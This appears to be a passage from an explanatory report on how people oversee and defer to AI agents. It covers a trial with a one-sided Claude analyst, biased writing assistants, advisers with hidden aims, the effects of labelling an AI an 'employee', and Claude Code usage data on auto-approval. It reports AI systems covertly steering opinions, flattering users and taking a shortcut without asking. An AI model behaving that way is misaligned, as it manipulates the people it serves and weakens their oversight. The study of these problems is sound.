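A participant could follow the agent because they had weighed its argument and found it good, or because it had already proposed something reasonable and objecting would take effort. Only the second case is clearly deference as the term is used here, because in the first the participant has formed a judgment, though after hearing only one side. The 86 per cent figure includes both cases, so it doesn't measure how often people deferred.

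Several results are consistent with the agent having persuaded participants. Participants could repeat its arguments later, and those who always followed it were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. Those who gave up a position they had already stated must at least have noticed that the agent disagreed. It is also sensible to be persuaded by a colleague's good argument. But if the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have argued about as well for the other recommendation, and most participants would apparently have accepted that argument instead.

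Other results are also consistent with participants going along with the agent. On 39 per cent of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The researchers suspect that many had no view when the agent first gave its own. Participants also had good reason to think the agent competent. 凤凰网 reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, against 6 per cent of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Someone who has just watched an agent write correct code may also trust its preferences about weighting. Beliefs about accuracy carried over between unrelated tasks in a similar way in Biswas and colleagues' experiment.

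Participants who go along with the agent can also end up persuaded by it. A participant might accept production weighting to save time, then adopt the agent's reasons when asked to defend the choice. By the end of the session, this person would be hard to distinguish from one who had weighed the argument at the start.

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent's argument persuaded people or they were mostly going along with it. An experiment could help answer this by having some agents state a preference without any argument. If people were mostly going along, a bare preference should work nearly as well. Researchers could also give participants a similar dataset a week later, with no agent. People who had been persuaded by the argument should make the same choice again, while those who had gone along should return to what they would have chosen alone.

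### Writing assistants with an opinion

Earlier experiments with writing assistants offer some evidence on how the two processes combine. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which the researchers had set up to generate arguments either that social media is good or that it is bad.

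The posts moved towards the assistant's side, and so did the writers' opinions in a survey afterwards. Of those who wrote alone, 35 per cent said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those who wrote with the favourable assistant.

Convenience explains only part of the effect on the posts. The effect was about half as large among people who spent four to six minutes writing as among those who finished in under 160 seconds. Jakesch and colleagues also doubt that new arguments gradually won people over, because the posts differed from the first sentence onwards. They suggest that writing in favour of a view may itself change what people believe, especially if they had no firm opinion before. An analyst who writes up a method the agent proposed could come to believe in it in the same way.

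Few of the writers noticed the assistant's bias. Only 10 per cent of those who agreed with its side said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), several of the same researchers repeated the work with 2,582 people and topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and most participants were unaware of its bias. *Science Advances* published the study in March 2026. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased suggestions changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did, which suggests that the arguments alone don't explain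 the shift. Writing the assistant's words can't fully explain it either, because Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale even among people who didn't accept the suggested text.

Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News, in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, that neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the shift in their opinions. A warning that an assistant may be biased doesn't supply the arguments the assistant left out.

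People can overlook an adviser's slant even when one option is worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios, and more than three-quarters of participants still called them helpful. A careful buyer could in principle have spotted that a recommended product didn't exist, but the analysts at Greenfields had no such flaw to find.

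### How far the result extends

The trial had only 50 participants, which is enough to establish an effect as large as 72 points but too few to establish a much smaller one. If about 25 people had an agent that favoured a roll-out and 25 had one that opposed it, a simple comparison of their recommendations would have a margin of error of roughly 27 points either way. The 17-point estimate is therefore compatible with both no direct effect on the recommendation and quite a large one.

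Participants also had little at stake. Greenfields was fictional and its data synthetic, so no farmer would lose a service because of a careless choice. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had worked in data analysis for two years or less. Someone who had worked with the cooperative for years might already have a firm view on weighting, and would have to defend it to members afterwards. Real stakes could make analysts think harder about each choice or rely more on an agent that seems competent.

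The trial also didn't include a human colleague with the same instructions. The first person to propose a method in a meeting often shapes what the others choose, so a confident colleague who argued for one side might have had as much influence as Claude. The trial measures the effect of a one-sided adviser who speaks early, but not how much of that effect depends on the adviser being an AI. Researchers could test this by changing only the label on the advice, as they did with the Greek teachers.

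Even if a colleague would have influenced analysts just as much, colleagues differ from one another, whereas the agent's choices varied little. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran it without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. In the trial, coin flips decided which side the agent took, so it pushed analysts in both directions. In ordinary use, it would push most of them in the same direction. If ten teams used this agent to evaluate ten farm programmes, readers might think ten experts had independently chosen the same method. However, the agent may argue less firmly when it is not told to take a side, so its influence on each team could be weaker than in the trial.

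The researchers suggest that agents could present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Turner recommends standing instructions that make the agent point out judgment calls and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. KIberblick advises people to write down which way they lean before they prompt the agent. The trial gives some reason to doubt that writing it down is enough, since participants who had already taken a side gave it up in most cases where the agent disagreed. Having the agent argue for each option would address the one-sidedness more directly, but the trial didn't test this, and the agent would still choose which arguments to include and how well to present them.

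## Experiments on presenting AI as a tool, an employee or a person

A company can introduce the same invoice agent to its finance team as matching software or as "Penny from accounts payable". In the economic models, the name shouldn't affect how carefully managers check the agent's work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Across all the managers in the experiment, presenting an AI system as an employee instead of a tool had no statistically significant effect on how many errors they caught, how often they asked for further review or whom they held responsible. Larger differences appeared among managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts, and most of the publicity has been about this group's results.

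Emma Wiles is a professor at Boston University. The other three researchers work at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on adopting AI. Their detailed figures come from a March 2026 draft marked "preliminary". *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) describes a version published on 1 July with the same pattern of results.

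### The same documents from three authors

The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, then invited them back about a week later for the experiment. After dropping 44 people who failed an attention check, they analysed data from 813. The draft dates the survey and experiment to January 2025, but the trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard and colleagues, 2026), dates them to January 2026, so the draft's year is probably a mistake.

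Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. Everyone in a given field saw the same documents, but the introduction came in three versions:

- **AI tool (261 managers):** you drafted these with an AI tool that you recently started using.
- **AI employee (274 managers):** ALEX-3, your AI employee, drafted these. It joined your team six months ago, reports to you and appears on the department's organisational chart.
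- **Human employee (278 managers):** Alex, your employee, drafted these. Alex also joined six months ago, reports to you and appears on the chart.

The main measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of the errors that a manager caught) with precision (the share of the manager's flags that were real errors):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 items, of which eight are errors. Her recall is 40 per cent, her precision is 67 per cent and her F1 score is 50 out of 100. She can't raise the score much by flagging everything, because her precision would fall sharply.

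Managers in the tool group scored 48 on average and caught about 41 per cent of the errors. Managers in the AI employee group scored almost exactly the same. The margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the experiment rules out a large average effect of the label on accuracy but not a small one.

The researchers asked managers twice whether they wanted someone else to review the documents as well. The first time, a request carried no penalty, and nearly everyone made one. The second time, managers who made a request gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. About 46 per cent of the tool group then requested a review. Managers also divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and their organisation's leaders.

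### Managers whose firms list agents on charts

The table shows the effect of presenting the system as an AI employee instead of a tool. For firms with agents on their organization charts, it also gives the tool group's baseline.

| | All managers | No agents on chart | Agents on chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score, out of 100 | No change | +2 | −7, from 44 |
| Requested further review at a possible cost | +3 points | −3 points | +22 points, from 50% |
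| Responsibility assigned to oneself | −2 points | +1 point | −9 points, from 51 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | +3 points | +2 points | +8 points, from 19 |

The 16 per cent reduction that appears in most accounts of the study is the fall in the F1 score, which dropped 7 points from 44. The share of errors that these managers caught fell from 37 per cent to about 30 per cent.

Some coverage applies the subgroup's result to everyone. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, writes that people caught 18 per cent fewer errors when the work came from an "AI employee". That is close to the drop at firms with AI agents on their organisation charts, but the March draft finds no such drop among managers as a whole.

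The rise in requests for further review partly reflects better decisions about when to ask for help. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, describes it as "passing the buck" in Rogelberg (2026), *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, and a request does create work for a colleague. But these managers had missed most of the errors, and the experiment rewarded anyone in that position who asked for help. Wiles and colleagues also recorded whether each manager made the rewarded choice. At firms with agents on their organization charts, the AI employee label raised the share who did by about 17 percentage points, from roughly half, even though their own reviews were worse.

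A company might still be worse off, because a second reviewer costs more than three tickets and may check no more carefully than the first, particularly if each assumes the other is responsible. The experiment didn't include a second reviewer, so it can't show how many errors both reviewers would have missed.

### How far to trust the subgroup result

The draft doesn't give the number of managers in each group whose firms had agents on their charts. Such managers made up 23 per cent of the survey. If they made up the same share of the 813, there were about 190 of them, or roughly 60 in each group. Only 713 managers have an accuracy score, so that measure would cover about 55 in each group.

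Estimates from groups this small are imprecise. A rough calculation from the draft's standard errors gives a range of almost nothing to about 13 points for the true fall in F1, and 8 to 36 points for the true rise in requests. Statistically significant results from small groups also tend to overstate the effect, because a modest effect reaches significance only when chance makes it look larger.

The researchers' argument depends on whether the label affected managers at these firms differently from managers elsewhere. The p-value for that difference is about 0.03 for accuracy, 0.06 for responsibility assigned to oneself and below 0.005 for requests for further review. The draft reports more than twenty outcomes, of which one or two would usually fall below 0.05 by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the result for requests, but it may explain the result for accuracy.

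It isn't clear whether the researchers planned to compare these firms before they saw the results. The public part of the registration lists the three groups and the main outcomes but doesn't mention charts, and the full analysis plan isn't public. But the researchers asked about charts in the first survey, before anyone read about ALEX-3, so the label can't have influenced those answers.

Wiles and colleagues also didn't randomly assign which firms put agents on their charts. Firms that do so are larger, with 31 per cent employing more than 10,000 people compared with 17 per cent of other firms, and their participating managers were more junior. The researchers checked whether daily AI use, working in technology or working at a large firm produced the same pattern. None did, which makes those explanations less likely. But managers at firms with agents on their charts may have worked with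 real agents that performed well and assumed that ALEX-3 was like them. In that case their experience would explain the result, and a company couldn't avoid the problem by taking its agents off the chart.

The experiment is therefore a good reason to repeat the test with several hundred managers from such firms, but it doesn't yet reliably show how many errors a company would miss by calling its agent an employee.

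### Blaming a system that nobody can discipline

Wiles and colleagues explain their result by who seems responsible for a mistake. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool is checking her own work, as she would with a spreadsheet, and any error is hers. If an employee drafts the budget, the manager is supervising someone else's work, and that person shares the blame. Calling the AI system an employee encourages her to see its work as someone else's and to assign it some of the blame for errors.

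This division can work with a human employee because Alex can lose a bonus or a job over a careless budget, and so has a reason to get it right. ALEX-3 has no bonus or job to lose, so if the manager hands it part of the responsibility, nobody who can face consequences takes that part on. She keeps the formal authority to approve, but puts less effort into using it. The researchers call the gap between who seems responsible and who can answer for the error an "accountability wedge".

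Managers they interviewed described something similar. One said of an AI system's mistakes that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes another manager, who had an agent called Kevin at work. People there would ask why Kevin had made a mistake.

In the rule for when checking is worthwhile, this would lower L, the loss a manager expects to bear from an uncaught error. She would check less even if she thought the agent was no more accurate than before. That fits the finding that the label didn't make managers more confident in signing off on the documents. Wiles told Dunham that managers don't necessarily think the work is good, but feel that "it's already not my job".

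Wiles also told Dunham that managers assume their organisation wouldn't have given them a bad AI employee. This is a different explanation, based on a belief about quality. If that belief is mistaken, a company could correct it by publishing the agent's error rate, but that would do little for a manager who thinks the errors are someone else's problem. The extra requests for further review fit the responsibility explanation better, since people who trust a document have less reason to want it checked again.

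The experiment can't confirm either explanation. Managers divided up the responsibility after reviewing, so some may have reviewed badly and then shifted the blame. Researchers could test whether the label works by moving responsibility by telling half the managers that they will be held personally responsible for every missed error. If it does, the label should have much less effect on those managers.

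Like ALEX-3, the human employee Alex had been on the team for six months, reported to the manager and appeared on the chart. Managers reviewed Alex's work no less carefully than the tool's, so none of those details was enough to make them careless. At firms with agents on their charts, the estimates for Alex even showed slightly better reviews and fewer requests for further review. So the effect, if it is real, comes from combining "AI" with "employee".

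The draft paper also compares the AI employee directly with the human one, and reports that listing agents on charts makes exactly as much difference there as in the comparison with the tool. The two results have to match because the statistical model assumes that working at a firm that lists agents doesn't change how managers treat a human's draft relative to a tool's, so the second result isn't separate evidence.

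Other people may not share a manager's view of who is to blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) concludes that pairing an employee with AI can make that employee seem mainly responsible, even without good reason. Both findings could apply to the same budget. A manager at a firm with agents on its org chart may feel less responsible for ALEX-3's errors, while her colleagues hold her more responsible.

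### How common the practice is

In the survey, 31 per cent of managers said that their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said that their company lists AI agents on its organisation charts. About 85 per cent of the participants were from the United States, and the rest were from Canada and the European Union. All worked in human resources or finance and belonged to a network that companies pay for expert opinions, so the figures may not hold for other managers.

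The 23 per cent also covers two different practices, because the question asked about "org and/or work charts". An organisational chart shows who reports to whom, while a workflow chart may show only that an agent handles the second step of invoice processing. Just over half the managers at these firms said their leaders present AI as a teammate, and about three-quarters said their leaders present it as a tool, so many leaders evidently do both.

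The draft's example resembles the invoice agent that Ruth, Omar and Lena use. A finance department calls its accounts payable agent Heath Ledger, gives it a job description and holds monthly performance reviews. The agent's technology could be identical to that of an unnamed tool.

The software firm Lattice announced in 2024 that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human ones. According to Rogelberg, it withdrew some of the "rights" it had planned for them after people objected.

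### Names, voices and warmth

Other experiments test anthropomorphic features besides job titles, such as a voice, first-person speech or a warm manner. They often measure how much people say they trust the system, which is easier to record than whether they follow its advice. Fewer measure appropriate reliance, meaning whether people accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, although that matters most to someone approving invoices.

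The best-known early experiment is *The mind in the machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), in which 100 people used a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, others had a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and the rest had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a human voice. People with the named car trusted their car most, stayed calmer when another driver caused a crash, and blamed their car less for the crash than people with the nameless self-driving car did.

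By contrast, managers at some firms held ALEX-3 more responsible for the errors in the budget when it seemed more human. But those errors were apparently ALEX-3's own, while the crash was plainly someone else's fault, so people may give a human-like system the benefit of the doubt for an accident and still blame it for its own mistakes. The experiment also shows that trust can rise without any improvement in performance, because Iris drove exactly as well as the nameless car.

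De Visser and colleagues (2016), in *Almost human*, gave people advice from a computer, an animated character or a human, and gradually made the advice less reliable. People's trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like. That is useful if an adviser makes one unlucky mistake, but it can be harmful if the adviser has really deteriorated. If Penny's error rate tripled, her colleagues might take longer to notice than they would with unnamed software.

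*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Human-like features generally improved how people perceived robots and felt about them, but the analysis found no benefit for task performance. The studies involved robots, some with bodies and faces, so the result is only a rough guide to software agents.

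Experiments with language models have given less consistent results. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn and colleagues showed 2,165 Americans answers from what seemed to be a language model. People who both read and heard the answers rated the information as more accurate than those who only read them. Replacing "the system" with "I" raised those ratings in only one of the contexts tested. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement and Trust Globally* (2025), Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 3,500 people in ten countries hold open-ended conversations with an AI system. Human-like design made the system seem more human but didn't reliably increase engagement or trust. Some features that raised trust in Brazil lowered it in Japan.

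First-person speech can even help people judge when to rely on an AI. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and let some of them see answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included first-person doubt, such as the phrase in the title, people trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Making an agent sound human could therefore help people check it, provided that it expresses doubt where doubt is warranted.

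Warmth may affect a model's answers as well as how people respond to them. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable...*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained five models to sound warmer. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, depending on the task, and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. The study didn't measure how much people relied on the models, but someone who trusted a warmer version as much as the original would accept more wrong answers.

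Giving an AI human features can also lead people to apply human prejudices to it. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025), teams of three worked under a human or AI manager that the researchers presented as male, female or neither. The manager chose one team member for an award. People who did not get the award judged female managers more harshly, especially female AI managers. Naming an agent Penny may therefore change how staff react to its decisions, regardless of the quality of its work.

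None of these experiments involved an agent that carried out a long task and then waited for approval. They give some reason to expect that giving an agent a name or a voice will raise people's trust in it, at least in some countries, but little basis for predicting how many of its errors people will catch.

### The case for calling an agent a colleague

People who defend the label mostly want agents to be managed more. The American bank BNY introduced what it calls "digital employees" in 2025. Its chief information officer, Leigh-Ann Russell, says in Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, that the bank onboards, governs and continuously monitors them, "while accountability always remains with our people". Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, argues that giving agents defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluations helps leaders decide which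 work to give to a machine. It can also make an agent's purpose clearer to staff, who may adopt it more readily if it solves a problem that already annoys them.

Ferrazzi and Smith add that agents stop fitting the idea of a tool as they become more independent. Someone who uses a tool starts it, looks at the output and moves on, which is enough for summarising a meeting but not for an agent that runs a purchasing process for weeks. They argue that calling the agent a teammate reminds people to brief it, question it and decide what it may do alone. The same agent might need to be supervised as closely as an intern on an unfamiliar job, but much less on a routine one. Both work for a firm that coaches companies on human-AI teams, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

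The experiment with ALEX-3 weakens the claim that the word "employee" itself prompts these habits. At firms with agents on their org charts, managers scrutinized the AI employee less than they scrutinized Alex. Calling the AI an employee also didn't make managers more willing to coach the first draft's author, whereas describing the author as a human employee raised their willingness by about 8 percentage points.

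But ALEX-3 had a job title and a place on the chart without review standards or a named owner. BNY says it also provides governance, a combination the experiment didn't test. Wiles's advice is close to the bank's. She told Dunham that "every agent is owned by a person", who should answer for whatever it does. Kropp told Rogelberg that the researchers are telling companies to expect a change in behaviour and manage it, but aren't telling them to keep agents off their charts.

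A company can adopt every practice the defenders recommend, from a written role to a regular evaluation, and still call its agent "invoice matching". Ruth already does most of them. The defenders would need to show that the word "employee" makes companies more likely to adopt these practices, and their evidence so far consists of examples from firms that use the word. Researchers could separate the effect of the label from the effect of having a named human owner by randomly varying both. If the defenders are right, the label should do no harm, and perhaps some good, when the agent has an owner.

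O'Donnell also argues that the word suggests skills and responsibilities the software doesn't have, and makes it easy for companies to blame the software for human decisions. The economist Daron Acemoglu told O'Donnell that marketing agents as replacements for people is "a losing proposition", and that developers should design them to extend what people can do. One manager in Krass's article said that putting AI on the chart is a way to make people feel easily replaceable.

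### Whether the label increases adoption

Kropp, Bedard and colleagues write in BCG's summary of the research that many leaders use the label because they expect it to make AI feel less foreign to staff or to impress investors and customers. The survey and the experiment give different impressions of whether it works.

In the survey, managers whose leaders present AI as a teammate or employee were keener to adopt it and more optimistic about their work. They also worried more about their jobs and trusted their company less in how it would use AI. Managers whose leaders present AI as a tool were also keen to adopt it, without the extra worry. These are correlations. A company with enthusiastic staff may be more likely to talk about AI teammates, and so may one that plans to cut jobs.

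In the experiment, the AI employee label had no significant effect on interest in adopting AI, willingness to spend time learning it or worry about job security. Rogelberg reports that the label raised concern about being replaced by 7 per cent and lowered trust by 10 per cent, and BCG's summary lists damage to trust and professional identity as findings of the experiment. The March draft supports neither claim, because it reports no experimental effect on job security and its evidence on trust and professional identity comes from the survey.

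The experiment was a weak test of adoption, though, because about nine in ten managers in the tool group already wanted to adopt AI tools, which left the label little room to raise that figure. Leaders hope to reassure reluctant staff, but the participants were mostly enthusiastic managers who read one paragraph about ALEX-3 and never worked with it.

One result favours the employee label. About 58 per cent of managers in the tool group said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, and reading about ALEX-3 raised that share by 11 percentage points. Familiarity may make the idea less strange, as the leaders in BCG's summary expect. But feeling comfortable with an AI employee doesn't show that managers would use one, or use it well.

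Ferrazzi and Smith cite a field experiment at Procter & Gamble as evidence that AI teammates bring richer collaboration. In the experiment, which Lakhani and colleagues report in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), professionals developed ideas for new products with or without AI. Commercial staff who used AI included more technical thinking in their proposals, and research staff who used it included more commercial thinking. This is good evidence that AI can spread expertise. But the experiment compared working with AI to working without it, so the staff might have gained just as much from AI presented as a tool.

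How people organise their collaboration with AI also matters. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) studied 388 employees at a large American retailer who all had the same AI tool. Some had to follow a set procedure for using it in pairs, and they produced worse documents. The researchers work at Microsoft, which sells such tools.

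## Usage records from deployed agents

Few participants in the experiments used an AI system for more than an hour or two. Usage records come from people who chose an agent for their own work, and some have used it for months. The companies that sell agents hold most of these records. Much of the published detail comes from Anthropic and is about Claude Code, so it mainly describes people writing software.

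### What the records measure

Some of the data is telemetry, meaning events that software logs automatically, such as a click on "approve" or a change of settings. The rest comes from transcripts. To protect users' privacy, researchers usually have a language model read each transcript and answer fixed questions about it, and see only the totals themselves.

The main measures are below. A turn is the work an agent does after one instruction, until it finishes, asks a question, or is stopped by the user.

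| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve rate | Sessions in which the agent acts without asking | Rules set beforehand and checks made afterwards |
| Interruption rate | Turns that the user stops midway | People who watched and saw nothing wrong |
| Turn length | Time from the agent's start to its stop | Whether the agent was working or waiting |
| Decision share | Decisions that a classifier credits to the user | The agent's influence on those decisions |

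A classifier's answers depend on how researchers word the questions. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which covers 250,000 conversations, uses a classifier to judge how much control the person kept. One possible answer is that the person and the AI "form equal partnership, outperforming either alone". A transcript can show that they shared the work, but not how well either would have done alone.

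*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) uses files that people on GitHub, a code-sharing site, write to set up agents for particular jobs. Someone who writes such a file has clearly decided to hand the job over, whereas it's often unclear from a chat whether the AI did a task or only helped. But the file doesn't show whether its author checks the results.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people's habits change as they use Claude Code more. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people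 with about ten sessions.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight. In its interpretation, new users approve actions one at a time and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

Some of the rise in interruptions would happen even if nobody watched more closely. A user who sees a permission prompt can stop the agent by rejecting it, but a user on auto-approve has to interrupt. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise. For the setting alone to produce these figures, people would have to interrupt about 21 per cent of turns with auto-approve on and only 1 per cent with it off. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, or they may watch more closely.

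Many interruptions have little to do with oversight. Users stepped in to correct Claude or supply missing technical context in 32 per cent of interruptions. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If these proportions hold for experienced users, experienced users interrupt to correct Claude or supply context in about 3 per cent of turns.

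The averages may also combine users who watch the screen after turning on auto-approve with users who walk away. Those who reach 750 sessions are unusual too. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so these users averaged about five sessions a day. Anyone who had a bad experience with the agent would probably have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

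*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) provides an independent check, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns. They more often let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure, which they did after about 46 per cent of turns.

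Developers objected about as often in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the code they kept. They evidently still judged the agent's work when they left the writing to it, so these objections support Anthropic's reading better than the interruption rate does.

But people can object only to what they notice. A developer can complain repeatedly about a page's layout without ever looking at how the site stores passwords. An automated scanner found that vibe coding introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents both wrote code and 0.12 when people wrote it all. The projects may have differed in other ways, so lack of review may not explain the whole gap.

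Watching an agent may also replace other checks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, proposes as a hypothesis for later work to test that those who watch and interrupt an agent review its approval requests less closely. The usage records show that some experienced users still direct their agents, but not how many.

### Agents that stop to ask

Anthropic also studied agents that other companies build on its models. It could see only individual tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. Humans had some involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67 per cent on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

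Both figures are probably too high. Claude did the classifying, and Anthropic checked its answers and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, a person might have written the message an agent was moderating, but nobody was supervising the agent.

An agent can involve a person by stopping to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In about 35 per cent of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches. It asked the person to clarify a vague request in 13 per cent and sought approval in 11 per cent. In most of the others, it asked for test results or for access to something, such as a password.

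In Baumann and colleagues' sessions, by contrast, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The two studies cover different people and months, and they may differ on what counts as a question, such as whether offering two approaches is a request for clarification. So it remains unclear whether agents stop to ask more often than people stop them.

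Questions also give people less control than they seem to. The agent decides when to ask and which options to offer, and it can't ask about a problem it hasn't recognised. In the fruit-fly case, a question about how to average the flies' speeds would have exposed the shortcut, but the agent chose a method without asking.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning and execution, and credited each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

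At those averages, in a session with 10 planning decisions and 20 execution decisions, the user would make 7 of the planning decisions and 4 of the execution decisions. Claude would make the other 19, including 3 planning decisions.

The 70 per cent may overstate how much of the planning starts with users. A user who picks one of three approaches that Claude proposed appears to have made the decision, although Claude chose the options. In the farm-programme trial, a classifier would probably also have attributed to participants the choices the agent had persuaded them to make.

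Users who planned less also gave Claude more to do at a time. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. The average rose to about 16 when Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions, and fell to about eight when users made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions.

Expertise complicates this pattern. Claude rated each user's knowledge of the task, from novice to expert. A novice's instruction led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts handed over longer stretches of work but also specified the work more precisely. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never programmed in Python but tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, then catches a case that the script mishandles at month-end. Ruth works similarly. If Claude worked unattended for a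 long time on the accountant's instructions, that would not mean the accountant was deferring to it.

Sessions also went better when the user had more expertise. Novices reached "verified success" in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Knowing the subject seemed to matter more than being a programmer. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and people in other jobs 29 per cent.

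Part of the link between expertise and success may come from how the study measured them. Claude judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify, and verified success required evidence such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. A user who tells Claude to run the tests will look more expert and also leave more evidence of success. Comparing sessions with similar kinds and values of work, as the researchers did, doesn't remove this problem. On a looser measure that didn't require such evidence, at least partial success still rose from 77 per cent for novices to 91 or 92 per cent for the other groups, but that rating came from the same transcripts as the expertise ratings.

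Anthropic compared some of the classifications with telemetry. More than 90 per cent of the sessions that the classifier labelled as writing or changing code contained changed lines. But telemetry can't be used to check the split between users' and Claude's decisions, because the logs don't record whose idea something was.

### Permission prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but Anthropic reported in August 2026 that they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. A permission prompt usually concerns an execution decision, such as whether to run a particular command, while a plan sets out what the agent intends to do. The gap fits the June study, in which users kept most of the planning and left most of the execution to Claude.

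People may reject plans more often than prompts to approve commands because most commands are probably safe, while a competent plan may still not be what the user wants. Users can also usually understand a plan more easily than a technical command, so checking it takes less effort and is more likely to reveal a problem. Changes are easier at that stage too, because the agent hasn't done much work yet. Plans are therefore more worth checking, and even people with no psychological bias would reject more plans than prompts.

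A rejection may also be a small correction, as when a user likes nine steps of a plan but rejects it and explains how to change the tenth. The 39 per cent is best read as a rough minimum for how often users engage with plans, since they may also have read many of the plans they approved. The equivalent minimum for prompts is 3 per cent. The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests the true figure for prompts isn't much higher, at least among people with nothing of their own at risk.

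Many users had already arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent allow tools such as Python. A rule allowing Python is nearly as broad as one allowing any command, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. The share of users with these rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips permission checks altogether.

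*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference, so not every approval should be treated as a considered choice to trust the agent. It also recommends letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A developer who rejects a command to delete a folder may want to keep only that folder, or may never want the agent to delete anything. In the second case, the developer could set a rule once and wouldn't have to catch the next attempt.

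### When the default changes

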